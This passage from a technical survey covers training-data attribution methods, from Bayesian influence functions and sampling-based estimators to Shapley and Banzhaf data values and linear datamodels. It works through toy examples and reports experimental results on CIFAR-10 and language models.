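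For the ten copies, a standard normal prior and observations of 1 with unit variance reproduce the original regulariser and losses. The posterior is normal with mean 10/11 and variance 1/11. The covariance of θ with one copy's loss is −1/121, so the Bayesian influence is 1/121, as before. When the copies have total weight W, the posterior mean is W/(W + 1), the same as the original response function. Averaging over the posterior therefore leaves the elevenfold error for removing all ten copies unchanged.

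The Bayesian and ordinary influence functions can differ. When the posterior is approximately normal, the ordinary influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one, and the next term is −½ tr(H_φ H⁻¹ Hᵢ H⁻¹), where H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the behaviour and the example's loss. Because of this term, an example that the model fits perfectly can still have Bayesian influence. Suppose we drop the prior for the ten copies and measure the loss on an eleventh copy. The trained model fits every copy exactly, so each copy's ordinary influence is zero. Its Bayesian influence is −0.005 because each copy narrows the posterior around θ = 1 and so lowers the average loss.

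### Sampling around one trained model

Sampling from the full posterior of a large network is infeasible. Kreer and colleagues instead sample near one trained model θ̂. They replace the prior with a normal distribution centred on θ̂, which adds a penalty of ½γ‖θ − θ̂‖². To leading order, the resulting covariance gives the damped influence function, with γ as the damping constant. Their method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is a noisy form of training:

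1. Start at θ̂.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch, with an extra pull back towards θ̂.
3. Add random noise to the parameters.
4. Record the loss on every training and test example of interest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over several independent chains, then compute the covariances.

The method scores all pairs of training and test examples at once. For language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it took as little as a hundredth of the time EK-FAC took when there were few test examples.

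The researchers tested the method on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, retraining it from scratch on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 images. Its LDS matched that of EK-FAC within the margin of error, and both scored higher than TRAK and plain gradient similarity. However, all the methods' scores varied substantially when the researchers repeated the experiment with new seeds. They concede that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

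Details of the test may have contributed. The model used for attribution was trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models were trained for only one. The LDS formula in the paper also ranks test images within each retrained model, whereas the usual formula ranks retrained models for each test image. If the code followed the paper's formula, the results are not comparable with LDS values elsewhere.

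The method did worse on a small language model, Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Even after a wide search over its settings, its LDS on random halves of the data was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of sampling.

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, obtain varied models by fine-tuning. For each model, they draw a random subset of the training data and a random number ξᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example. Starting from the trained parameters θ₀, they minimise the average of

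ℓᵢ(θ) − 2ξᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Since 2ξᵢ has mean 1, the extra term cancels the gradient at θ₀ on average, and its random part moves the model slightly in a random direction. Where the outer products of the examples' gradients sum to roughly the Hessian, as they should for a well-specified likelihood, these movements have a covariance proportional to H⁻¹. The covariance between two examples' losses across the models is then proportional to the influence function. Pan and colleagues found that correlations worked better than covariances and used them in their experiments.

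On CIFAR-10, Daunce had a higher LDS than TRAK and was about level with EK-FAC. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 maths examples, removed between 500 and 3,000 of the examples Daunce ranked highest, and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they used rankings from LoGra, a version of the influence function that compresses gradients. They repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and 20,000 instruction-following examples, removing between 5,000 and 17,500. LoGra did slightly better at 5,000 and Daunce at larger removals. The removals reached 87.5% of the fine-tuning data, but the tests only show that the rankings find damaging removals, not whether the scores predict how much damage each removal does.

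### Information lost without a group

Tailor and colleagues score a group S by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log v plus a constant. If removing S raises the variance from v to v₋ₛ, the score is ½ log(v₋ₛ/v).

For the ten copies, the posterior variance of θ is 1/11 with all of them and 1/(11 − k) after removing k. In nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, the scores are:

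| Copies removed | Information lost | Sum of single-copy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.303 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 1.199 | 0.477 |

The group score accounts for the fact that the copies are substitutes, while the sum of single scores is again too low. But the variance doesn't depend on the labels. If every copy had the label −1, the trained θ would change sign, but the table would stay the same. This score can therefore identify data that a prediction depends on, but not what the model would predict without that data.

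To apply the idea to a neural network, Tailor and colleagues approximate the network as linear around its trained parameters and treat classification as regression. They also try a score that takes less compute, information gain, which measures how much a group would reduce uncertainty if it were the only training data.

In one test, they stamped a small pattern on 1% of CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to the next class. Each original class had its own pattern and 50 stamped images. Given a stamped test image, the information-loss score ranked all 50 training images with the same pattern in its top 50. EK-FAC found 5.8% of them and TRAK 0.9%. Comparing internal representations found 98.5%, so similarity was nearly enough to solve this task. The language-model experiments of Li and colleagues included harmless decoys that misled representation similarity, but this test had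 no harmless training images with the same pattern.

Another test retrained models on only 500 of the 50,000 training images, about as far from the full dataset as attribution tests go. Models trained on images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images, 23.2% for EK-FAC and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of the deficit for EK-FAC and TRAK came from choosing too many images of some classes. Choosing the same number from each class raised their accuracy considerably, but both still did worse than information gain.

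### An exact formula for any removal

The Bayesian setting also has an exact formula for removing a group of any size. Removing S multiplies the old posterior by the inverse of the group's likelihood. The importance weight of a model is therefore

u(θ) = exp(Σ_{i∈S} ℓᵢ(θ)),

and the average behaviour after the removal is E[φu]/E[u], with both averages taken over the old posterior. In principle, we could sample models once and then predict the effect of removing any group by giving more weight to the models that fit it badly. No retraining would be necessary.

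When we remove k of the ten copies, u = exp(½k(1 − θ)²). The old posterior density is proportional to exp(−(11/2)(θ − 10/11)²), so the coefficient of θ² in the exponent of the integrand for E[u] is ½k − 11/2. This is negative for every k up to ten, so the integral is finite and the formula is valid even when we remove all the copies.

The variance of u also depends on E[u²]. Squaring u doubles its exponent, so the coefficient becomes k − 11/2, which is negative only when k is at most five. Removing six or more copies therefore gives the importance weights infinite variance.

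To estimate the fall in θ with a standard error of a tenth of its size, we would need about 3,400 independent samples if we remove one copy and 74,000 if we remove five. If we remove more than five, the importance weights have infinite variance. The estimate still converges, but its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. When we remove all ten, the new posterior is the prior. Half of the prior lies below θ = 0, where only about one old sample in 800 falls, and about 16% lies below −1, where we would expect one old sample in eight billion. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of θ is typically around 0.7, when the true answer is 0.

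For quadratic losses in general, u has finite variance only if H − 2B is positive in every direction, where B is the group's Hessian. The group must therefore supply less than half of the curvature in every direction, a condition that coherent groups are the most likely to violate. Even with random groups, importance weighting can leave few effective samples when the model has many parameters. If a group supplies a quarter of the curvature in each of p directions, the effective number of samples is at most 0.943ᵖ times the actual number. That is at most 0.3% with 100 parameters and essentially zero with 1,000.

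The formula is exact, but we can only estimate it from the models we sampled, which may not include the relevant ones after a large removal. We could assume that the posterior is normal and extrapolate its shape, which amounts to taking a Newton step. But this subtracts the ten copies' curvature from an estimated total of 11, so a 5% error in the posterior variance changes the remaining curvature from 1 to about 0.5 or 1.6.

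Local sampling does not solve the problem either. Suppose we replace the prior with the penalty that pulls θ towards its trained value of 10/11. If γ is above 10, the importance weights for removing all ten copies have finite variance. But the exact fall in θ under this local posterior is then less than 0.046, compared with a true fall of 0.909, because only the pull towards 10/11 remains after the removal.

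### Whether averaging smooths the response

Averaging over models can smooth out jumps in the response function. For example, the loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 − hθ has a positive minimum that vanishes when the net pull of the data, h, falls below −0.385. If we draw starting points from a standard normal distribution and run gradient descent to convergence, a run that starts at 0.1 ends at 1 when h = 0. Once h falls below −0.099, the peak between the two valleys is to the right of 0.1, so the same run ends in the negative valley. A run that starts at 0.3 switches at −0.273. Because runs switch at different values of h, their average changes gradually.

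The slope of this average at h = 0 is 1.30, but the influence function gives 0.5 in both valleys. The other 0.80 comes from runs that switch valleys, and averaging the influence functions of many trained models leaves it out. Averaging derivatives through finite training runs would include it in theory, but it would come from rare runs that start very close to the peak and have very large derivatives, so an average over a modest number of seeds would usually leave it out too.

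Averaging over runs doesn't remove every jump. Just before the positive minimum vanishes, 28% of the runs still end there. When it vanishes, all of these runs move to the other valley, and the average falls by 0.49, compared with 1.73 for a single model that followed the minimum.

A Bayesian average has no jump in this example, but its response can still curve so sharply that a derivative predicts the effect of large changes poorly. If the posterior is proportional to exp(−10 × loss), the average θ is 0 at h = 0, where its slope is 8.7. Linear extrapolation to h = −0.4 predicts an average of −3.5, while the actual average is about −1.1.

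### Questions about one particular model

An average over training runs may not describe any model that training produces. At h = 0, for example, the average θ is zero, but each run ends at 1 or −1.

Even the full distribution doesn't show what would have happened to a particular model. Suppose that removing a hospital's data would change a patient's diagnosis from right to wrong in 10% of training runs, and from wrong to right in another 10%. A fifth of the models would give a different diagnosis, but the proportion of correct models would stay the same, so every measure of distributional influence on this diagnosis would be zero.

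A developer deciding whether to buy the hospital's data needs to know the data's influence on the distribution of models, because the next model will come from a new run. An investigator asking why a deployed model misdiagnosed the patient needs to know the data's influence on the run that produced that model, and could retrain with the same seed or use a metagradient. Retraining with the same seed still requires choosing how to remove the data. We can leave gaps in the batches that contained the hospital's patients, or fill the gaps with later examples, which changes the rest of the training order.

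## Shapley and Banzhaf values as averages over all subsets

An example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, as we saw with the ten copies. The leave-one-out effect measures it only when all the other data is present. Scores from game theory instead average the effect over many subsets of the other data, from none of it to all of it.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

The function f(S) gives the behaviour of a model trained only on the examples in S. It is the response function with weight 1 on each example in S and 0 on the rest. Researchers in this area usually measure performance, such as accuracy on held-out data, and call f the utility function. The marginal contribution of example i to S is f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S).

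Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953. It averages example i's marginal contribution over all orders in which the n examples could be added. Since i is equally likely to arrive at any position, this equals

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [average of f(S ∪ i) − f(S) over all subsets S of k other examples],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. A copy that arrives when k copies are already present raises θ by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). The ten possible contributions run from 1/2 down to 1/110, and their average is 1/11, or 0.091.

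The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: an example that never changes f scores zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of two behaviours, each score is the sum of the scores for those behaviours.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total, f(all examples) − f(no examples).

Efficiency holds because the contributions in any one order are the successive steps from the empty dataset to the full one, so they add up to the total change. The ten copies' values therefore sum to 0.909, as they did under the Aumann-Shapley value.

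Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, brought this value into machine learning as a fair way to credit people for their data. They listed only the first three axioms and claimed that these determine the formula up to a constant and that the leave-one-out effect violates them. But the leave-one-out effect satisfies all three, and violates only the fourth, efficiency, which the Shapley value satisfies.

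### Estimating the value by sampling

An exact calculation trains a model on every subset, which means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models for 1,000 patients. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average instead:

1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Train on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, recording the change in performance each time.
3. Stop once the performance is within a small tolerance of the full model's, and count the remaining contributions as zero.
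4. Repeat with new orders until the average contributions settle.

*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) states that r² log(2/δ)/(2ε²) random orders of the training examples are enough to estimate one example's score within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, where r is the width of the range of possible contributions. A change in accuracy lies between −1 and 1, so r is 2. An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 74,000 orders. With 1,000 examples, and without stopping any order early, that requires 74 million retrainings.

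This bound is pessimistic, because most contributions are far smaller than 1. But an error of 0.01 is too large to be useful, because if 1,000 examples share an accuracy of at most 1, their average score is at most 0.001.

Stopping early in each order saves a lot of computation. Scores based on only the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with scores from complete orders. Ghorbani and Zou also tried a faster method, Gradient Shapley, which trains one model per order, taking one gradient step per example, and credits each example with the change in performance during its step. The correlation between its scores and those from the slower method ranged from 0.57 to 0.97.

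One experiment used web search to collect 1,155 images of skin lesions and scored each image by its effect on accuracy for photographs labelled by experts. Deleting the images with negative scores and weighting the rest by their scores raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. This is good evidence that the scores separate useful data from bad data, which is easier than predicting how a model trained on a particular subset would perform.

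### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that machine learning does not need the efficiency axiom, which fixes the sum of the scores. Doubling every score changes the sum but not the ranking, and a ranking is enough to find bad data. Dropping efficiency leaves a family of scores, called semivalues, which differ only in how much weight they give to subsets of each size.

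The best-known semivalues have a common description. Choose a probability t, include each of the other examples with that probability, and measure what example i adds. The scores differ in how they choose t:

| Score | Choice of t | Weight on the empty subset | Score per copy | Sum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0% | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 0.2% | 0.036 | 0.36 |
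| Shapley value | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 10% | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| Beta Shapley (one version) | Density 4(1 − t)³ | 31% | 0.217 | 2.17 |

Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution. Kwon and Zou favour versions that put more weight on small subsets, because the effect of one example is hard to distinguish from noise in a large subset.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, also address noise but propose a different solution, the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power and gives every subset the same weight. They computed scores for 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings were almost entirely noise.

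Their argument compares two examples, i and j. The difference between their scores is a weighted sum of f(S ∪ i) − f(S ∪ j) over all subsets S that contain neither. Suppose that i is better than j by at least τ on average at every subset size. Wang and Jia define the safety margin as the smallest error in the measured performances, added up over all subsets as a sum of squares, that could reverse the ranking of some such pair. If a few subsets have most of the weight, small errors on those subsets are enough. If aₛ is the weight on S, the margin is proportional to

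Σₛ aₛ / √(Σₛ aₛ²),

which is largest when all the weights are equal. For ten examples, the Banzhaf value's margin is 16 times that of the leave-one-out effect, and the Shapley value's is 5.8 times.

Equal weights also make sampling cheaper. The Banzhaf value of i is the average of f over subsets with i, minus the average over subsets without it, so every trained model helps to estimate every example's score. (Fitting a linear datamodel to random halves of the data, without regularisation, gives the same scores.)

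However, the argument assumes that i's advantage over j is at least τ at every subset size. In practice the advantage usually shrinks as the subset grows, which is why Kwon and Zou favour small subsets. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) recommends medium-sized subsets. It shows that in several settings an example's expected contribution to a set of size k is at most of order 1/k, but also notes that models trained on very small sets are noisy.

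The Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight, but there are many more subsets of some sizes than of others. With 50,000 examples, nearly all subsets contain between 24,600 and 25,400 of them. For a large dataset, the Banzhaf value therefore measures the effect of adding an example to a random half of the data. These subsets are far from the full dataset, but their range of sizes is almost as narrow as a local measure's.

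### Two sources with the same scores

Suppose a model learns a skill from two data sources. The response function is w₁w₂ if the model needs both sources, and w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ if either one is enough.

| | Both needed | Interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with no source | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour with one source | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour with both sources | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
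| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

When both sources are needed, the one that arrives second gets all the credit, and when they are interchangeable, the first one does. Each source comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases. Its Banzhaf value is also 1/2.

The scores match because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains for the features of an input. The product w₁w₂ is an interaction worth 1, so each source gets half of it. In the interchangeable case, each source contributes 1 on its own and gets half of an interaction worth −1.

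A developer who is about to lose one source needs to know which case applies. The Shapley values predict a behaviour of 1/2 with one source left, which is wrong in both cases. The leave-one-out effects and the slopes at the full dataset both give the right answer, because they keep information that averaging over all subsets discards. But unlike the Shapley values, the leave-one-out effects add up to 2 or 0 instead of the two sources' combined effect of 1. Global averages and local scores can both hide interactions, though they hide different ones.

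### Choosing data by its scores

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this ambiguity in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. For n examples, f has 2ⁿ − 1 values on the nonempty subsets, and the Shapley calculation reduces them to n scores. For any list of scores and any two datasets, there are two utility functions that produce exactly those scores but rank the datasets in opposite orders. A rule that uses only the scores therefore can't do better than guessing if it has to work for every possible function.

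Real response functions are not arbitrary, so this worst case may be rare. The same paper shows that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values gives the best dataset of a given size when f is an increasing function of the sum of per-example weights. Both two-source functions have this form, since they depend only on how many sources are present. But the theorem doesn't help the developer decide whether one source is enough, because it only compares datasets of the same size.

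The experiments used logistic regression, and each estimate used the performances of 40,000 sampled subsets. On clean datasets, choosing the examples with the highest Data Shapley scores did slightly better or worse than choosing at random, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. After the researchers flipped many labels, Data Shapley matched or beat the best random subset, so it seems to work mainly when some of the data is bad.

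*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) attributes Data Shapley's failure to selecting the points with the highest scores. It breaks a complicated utility function into simpler ones on which Data Shapley works well. This may improve selection, but it also implies that one list of scores is not enough.

### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test example by a vote of the K closest training examples. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found that its Shapley values have an exact formula. Let f(S) be the number of correct labels among the K nearest examples in S, divided by K. Sort the N training examples from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th label is correct and 0 if it isn't. When N is at least K, start with the farthest example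 and work inwards:

φ_N = c_N/N,

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K] · [min(K, i)/i].

The recursion works because replacing example i + 1 with example i changes the vote only if exactly one of them has the correct label and fewer than K nearer examples are present. The last factor is the probability of the second condition when subsets are drawn with Shapley's weights.

Take K = 1 and three training examples, of which the nearest has the correct label, the second a wrong one and the third the correct one. Then:

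1. φ₃ = 1/3.
2. φ₂ = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.
3. φ₁ = −1/6 + 1 = 5/6.

The scores add up to 1, the performance on the full dataset. The second example has a leave-one-out effect of zero because the nearest example determines the prediction with or without it. Its Shapley value is negative because adding it to the third example alone would cause an error.

The calculation takes little more time than sorting, and Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) extends this work to weighted regression, and *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) extends it to Banzhaf values. *Local Shapley* (2026) applies a related idea to other models by considering only the training examples relevant to a given test example.

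This closed formula gives a global average, but it applies to nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which the effect of removing data is already easy to predict. To find the effect of deleting a hospital's patients, we delete them and look at the new nearest neighbours. Some researchers use the formula's scores as a substitute for a deep network's Shapley values, but the scores describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, and it is unclear how close they are to the network's own values.

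### Averaging over datasets as well

A Shapley value applies to one fixed dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) defines the distributional Shapley value as an example's expected Shapley value when the rest of the dataset is a random sample from a distribution. This value satisfies the first three axioms, but it satisfies efficiency only on average. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (Kwon, Rivas and Zou, 2020) derives analytic expressions for it in linear regression, binary classification and density estimation.

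The estimation of a mean shows how such an expression can arise. Suppose the model is the average of its training data, and its utility is minus the squared error from the true mean. The data has variance σ², and we add an observation at distance d from the true mean to k random others. The expected utility rises by

[σ²(2 + 1/k) − d²] / (k + 1)².

An observation within 1.41 standard deviations of the mean helps samples of every size, and one beyond 1.73 hurts samples of every size. An observation between these thresholds helps small samples and hurts large ones. Averaging over k therefore combines effects with opposite signs, and small samples contribute most to the average. For example, an observation at the mean adds 0.75σ² to the value of a sample of one but only 0.021σ² to that of a sample of nine.

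### In-Run Data Shapley

Retraining a large language model on thousands of subsets is infeasible. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the Shapley value to each training step separately. It scores a subset of the batch at step t by how much the loss on a validation example would fall if the update used only that subset, starting from the parameters that the real run had reached. The method computes each step's Shapley values from these scores and adds them up over the run, which is possible because the Shapley value is linear.

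Each step changes the loss only slightly, so they expand it in a Taylor series. Let g_v and H_v be the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss, and gᵢ the gradient of training example i. With learning rate η, the example's score for one step is approximately

η g_v·gᵢ − ½η² gᵢᵀ H_v Σⱼ gⱼ,

where the sum covers the batch. The first term is additive, so it is already a Shapley value, and keeping only this term gives TracIn. The second contains an interaction for each pair of examples, which the Shapley value splits equally. It lowers the scores of similar examples in the same batch when the validation loss curves upwards. For GPT-2, the first-order expansion of each step's effect had an error of under 10%, and the second-order one under 4%.

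Wang and colleagues compute these products without storing a separate gradient for each example. The first-order scores add almost nothing to the training time, and the second-order scores roughly double it. The method requires the validation data before training starts and is designed for plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) proposes a version for Adam.

The scores add up to the whole fall in loss over the run, apart from expansion errors, and in that sense they are global. But the method averages only over subsets of a single step's batch. Across steps, it uses only the order in which training used the data.

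With a batch size of one, In-Run Data Shapley is Gradient Shapley with one training order instead of many. Suppose two identical examples pull θ from 0 towards 1, each in its own step, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step moves θ to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75, so the examples score 0.5 and 0.25. If we retrain with only one of them, θ ends at 0.5 whichever we keep, so their ordinary Shapley values are 0.375 each.

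Like TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley predicts removals poorly, because every step starts from parameters trained on the full dataset. In the earlier example with ten training steps, each copy scores 0.1, so five score 0.5, but retraining without those five lowers θ by only 0.055. The ordinary Shapley values are also 0.1 each, but they summarise a utility function that has the right value for five copies, while the utility function in In-Run Data Shapley has the wrong one.

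The scores can still be useful for cleaning data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, and roughly 16% of the texts received negative second-order scores. After they removed these texts and retrained, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering by the influence function helped slightly less. As with Daunce, the retraining shows that the ranking is useful but does not test whether the predicted size of the effect is accurate.

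### Objections to the axioms and the averages

Symmetry gives a copy the same score as the original. An owner of one of the ten copies scores 0.091. If the owner submits it twice, there are 11 copies and the owner gets two shares of 1/12, or 0.167 in total, although θ rises by less than 0.008. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) relaxes symmetry to address this. One could, for example, allow only orders in which originals come before copies, but then someone has to decide which is the original. Ghorbani and Zou call their axioms a reasonable starting point and don't propose paying people exactly by their scores.

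The scores also depend heavily on models trained on very little data. For the ten copies, the empty subset accounts for 55% of each Shapley value and 3% of each Banzhaf value. In the example, a model trained on no data has θ = 0 because of the regulariser. What an untrained classifier should predict is largely a matter of convention, and so is a classifier's performance when its training data contains only one class. A developer who will never train on so little data may reasonably object to scores that depend on such models.

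Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue more broadly that small, reasonable changes to the utility function can shift the scores substantially, and that participants can exploit this freedom with little effort. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) found that on some datasets, switching from accuracy to the F1 score, another common measure of a classifier's performance, changed the rankings considerably. Banzhaf rankings were consistently the most robust. Ghorbani and Zou argue that a score should change when the question changes. This is a good answer for a researcher with a definite purpose, but a weaker one for contributors whose payment depends on someone else's choice of measure.

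### Hospitals as players

Grouping the data means much less computation, since there are far fewer groups than examples. Ghorbani and Zou treated each of 22 health centres in the UK Biobank, a large medical dataset, as one player. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict three kinds of cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They suspected that its patients were unusual, because age was the strongest predictor overall but did not differ significantly between Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients.

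The centres' values depended on the model. Across ten cancers, the values computed with logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with those from random forests and 0.32 with those from nearest neighbours.

Nottingham's value is an average over about two million combinations of the other 21 centres. A developer can't infer from a negative average that the model trained on all the centres would improve without Nottingham, because the centre might do harm in small datasets and help in the full one. The developer could check this by retraining once without Nottingham. An exact Shapley calculation includes this retraining, but the result has a weight of only 1/22.

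## Datamodels fitted to many retrained models

Shapley and Banzhaf values reduce the results of many training runs to one average per example. A datamodel is instead a function fitted to those results. It takes a list of the examples in a training set and predicts the behaviour of a model trained on them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced datamodels in *Datamodels* (2022) and found that a linear function often sufficed, even for deep networks.

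### The regression

For one test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed fraction α of the training examples.
2. Train a network on the subset from scratch and record its behaviour on the test image.
3. Repeat this for m subsets.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present.

Let zⱼ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the examples in subset j, and fⱼ the behaviour after training on it. The fit chooses one score θᵢ per example, and a constant θ₀, to minimise

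(1/m) Σⱼ (θ₀ + θ·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|.

The last term is the Lasso penalty, which sets many scores to exactly zero. Fitting to 300,000 trained networks without the penalty gave worse predictions than fitting to 10,000 with it.

The behaviour measured was the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. Recording only whether the answer was right would have given much less information, because the retrained networks were either all right or all wrong on over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

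Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million networks in total, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 21,404 satellite images:

| Fraction of data in each subset | CIFAR-10 networks | Their accuracy | Satellite networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 |

Training one CIFAR-10 network on half the data took 17 seconds on one GPU, so training 300,000 took about 59 GPU-days. The same networks are used for every test image.

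### How well the predictions held up

On new random halves of CIFAR-10, predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 retrained networks. This figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, which the constant θ₀ captures. Within a single test image, datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the outputs of retrained networks. Random variation between runs probably explains part of the difference.

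In a harder test, the researchers used datamodels to predict the effects of removing images from the full dataset, which is unlike any of the subsets used in the fit. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time and retrained 20 times for each removal. They chose the images in several ways, including by datamodel score, influence function and similarity of internal representations. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images. It stayed high when they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 data, though with more scatter.

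These groups were more coherent than random ones, since the images with the highest scores usually looked like the test image. Removing about 250 chosen training images was enough to make the average margin negative for about half of 300 test images. Removing 40 was enough for a fifth of them, while the best competing method needed to remove over 600. Retraining confirmed the error for over 90% of the 300 images.

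### Subsampled influence

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had already used networks trained on random subsets in 2020, to study memorisation. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, their estimate of the influence of training example i on a test example is

P(correct | i in the subset) − P(correct | i not in the subset).

When the test example is the training example itself, this quantity measures memorisation. It is large for an atypical image that the network gets right only after training on it. Feldman and Zhang found such images in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and removing them from the training set made the networks less accurate overall.

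This estimate needs only two averages and no regression. Ilyas and colleagues prove that with an unlimited number of networks trained on random halves of the data, it equals the score from an unpenalized linear fit to correctness. With a limited number, it predicts much less well than the full Lasso fit. Using 100,000 networks, the average rank correlation with the outputs of retrained networks was 0.053 for differences in correctness, 0.213 for differences in margin, and 0.320 for the full Lasso fit.

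### A slope at a different dataset

A datamodel score is not the slope of the response function at the full dataset. To see what it is, suppose we include each example i independently with probability tᵢ, and let F(t) be the expected behaviour of the resulting model. Then

∂F/∂tᵢ = E[f | i included] − E[f | i left out].

When every probability equals α, this is the datamodel score, apart from the penalty and the small difference between independent draws and subsets of a fixed size. So the score, like the influence function, is a derivative, but of a different function at a different point. The influence function measures the effect of slightly reducing one example's weight in the loss while all the others are present, whereas the datamodel measures the effect of leaving the example out completely, averaged over random selections of the others. When α = 1/2, this average is the Banzhaf value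 from the previous section.

The choice of α affects which groups the datamodel can detect. If a test image depends on a large group of similar images, a random 75% of the data nearly always contains plenty of them, so the fit gives each one a score near zero. A random 10% may contain almost none of them, so the fit divides the effect among them. Ilyas and colleagues checked this on a simulated regression with 125 examples and 150 yes-or-no features. They removed all the examples with a given feature and compared the actual effect with the datamodel's prediction. A small α gave the best predictions for features shared by many examples, and a large α for rarer features. A developer who wants to know the effect of a hospital's patients would have to choose α to suit the size of the group.

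### Why a linear function can fit

Ilyas and colleagues left open the question of why a linear function can predict the result of training a network. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) gave an answer that requires almost no knowledge of the network.

Suppose each of N examples is present with probability p, and let zᵢ be 1 if example i is present and 0 if not. Rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1:

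χᵢ = (zᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)).

Any function of the subset can then be written as a sum of 2ᴺ terms, one for each set S of examples:

f(z) = Σ_S c_S ∏_{i∈S} χᵢ.

The terms are uncorrelated, so the mean of f² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Let Bₖ be the part of that sum from sets with k members. B₀ is the square of the average behaviour, B₁ is the variance that the best linear fit explains, and B₂ + B₃ + … is the variance it leaves unexplained. The linear share of the variance is therefore B₁ / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …).

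We can estimate the missed part without fitting a datamodel:

1. Draw a random subset. Make a second one by keeping each example's status with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise.
2. Train on both subsets, multiply the two behaviours, and average over many such pairs. The result is h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + ….
3. Repeat for a few values of ρ, fit a curve, and read off B₀ and B₁.
4. Subtract them from h(1), which is the total.

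This takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs for an error of at most ε, regardless of the number of examples, N. Fitting the datamodel can take a number of runs proportional to N.

The same quantity gives a reason to expect a good linear fit. If two training sets that overlap only a little more than chance produce similar behaviour, h(ρ) is close to h(1) even for small ρ. The higher terms must then contribute little to h(1), because they shrink at least as fast as ρ². Saunshi and colleagues tested this with networks trained on random halves of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated error of the best linear fit was below 10% of the mean square.

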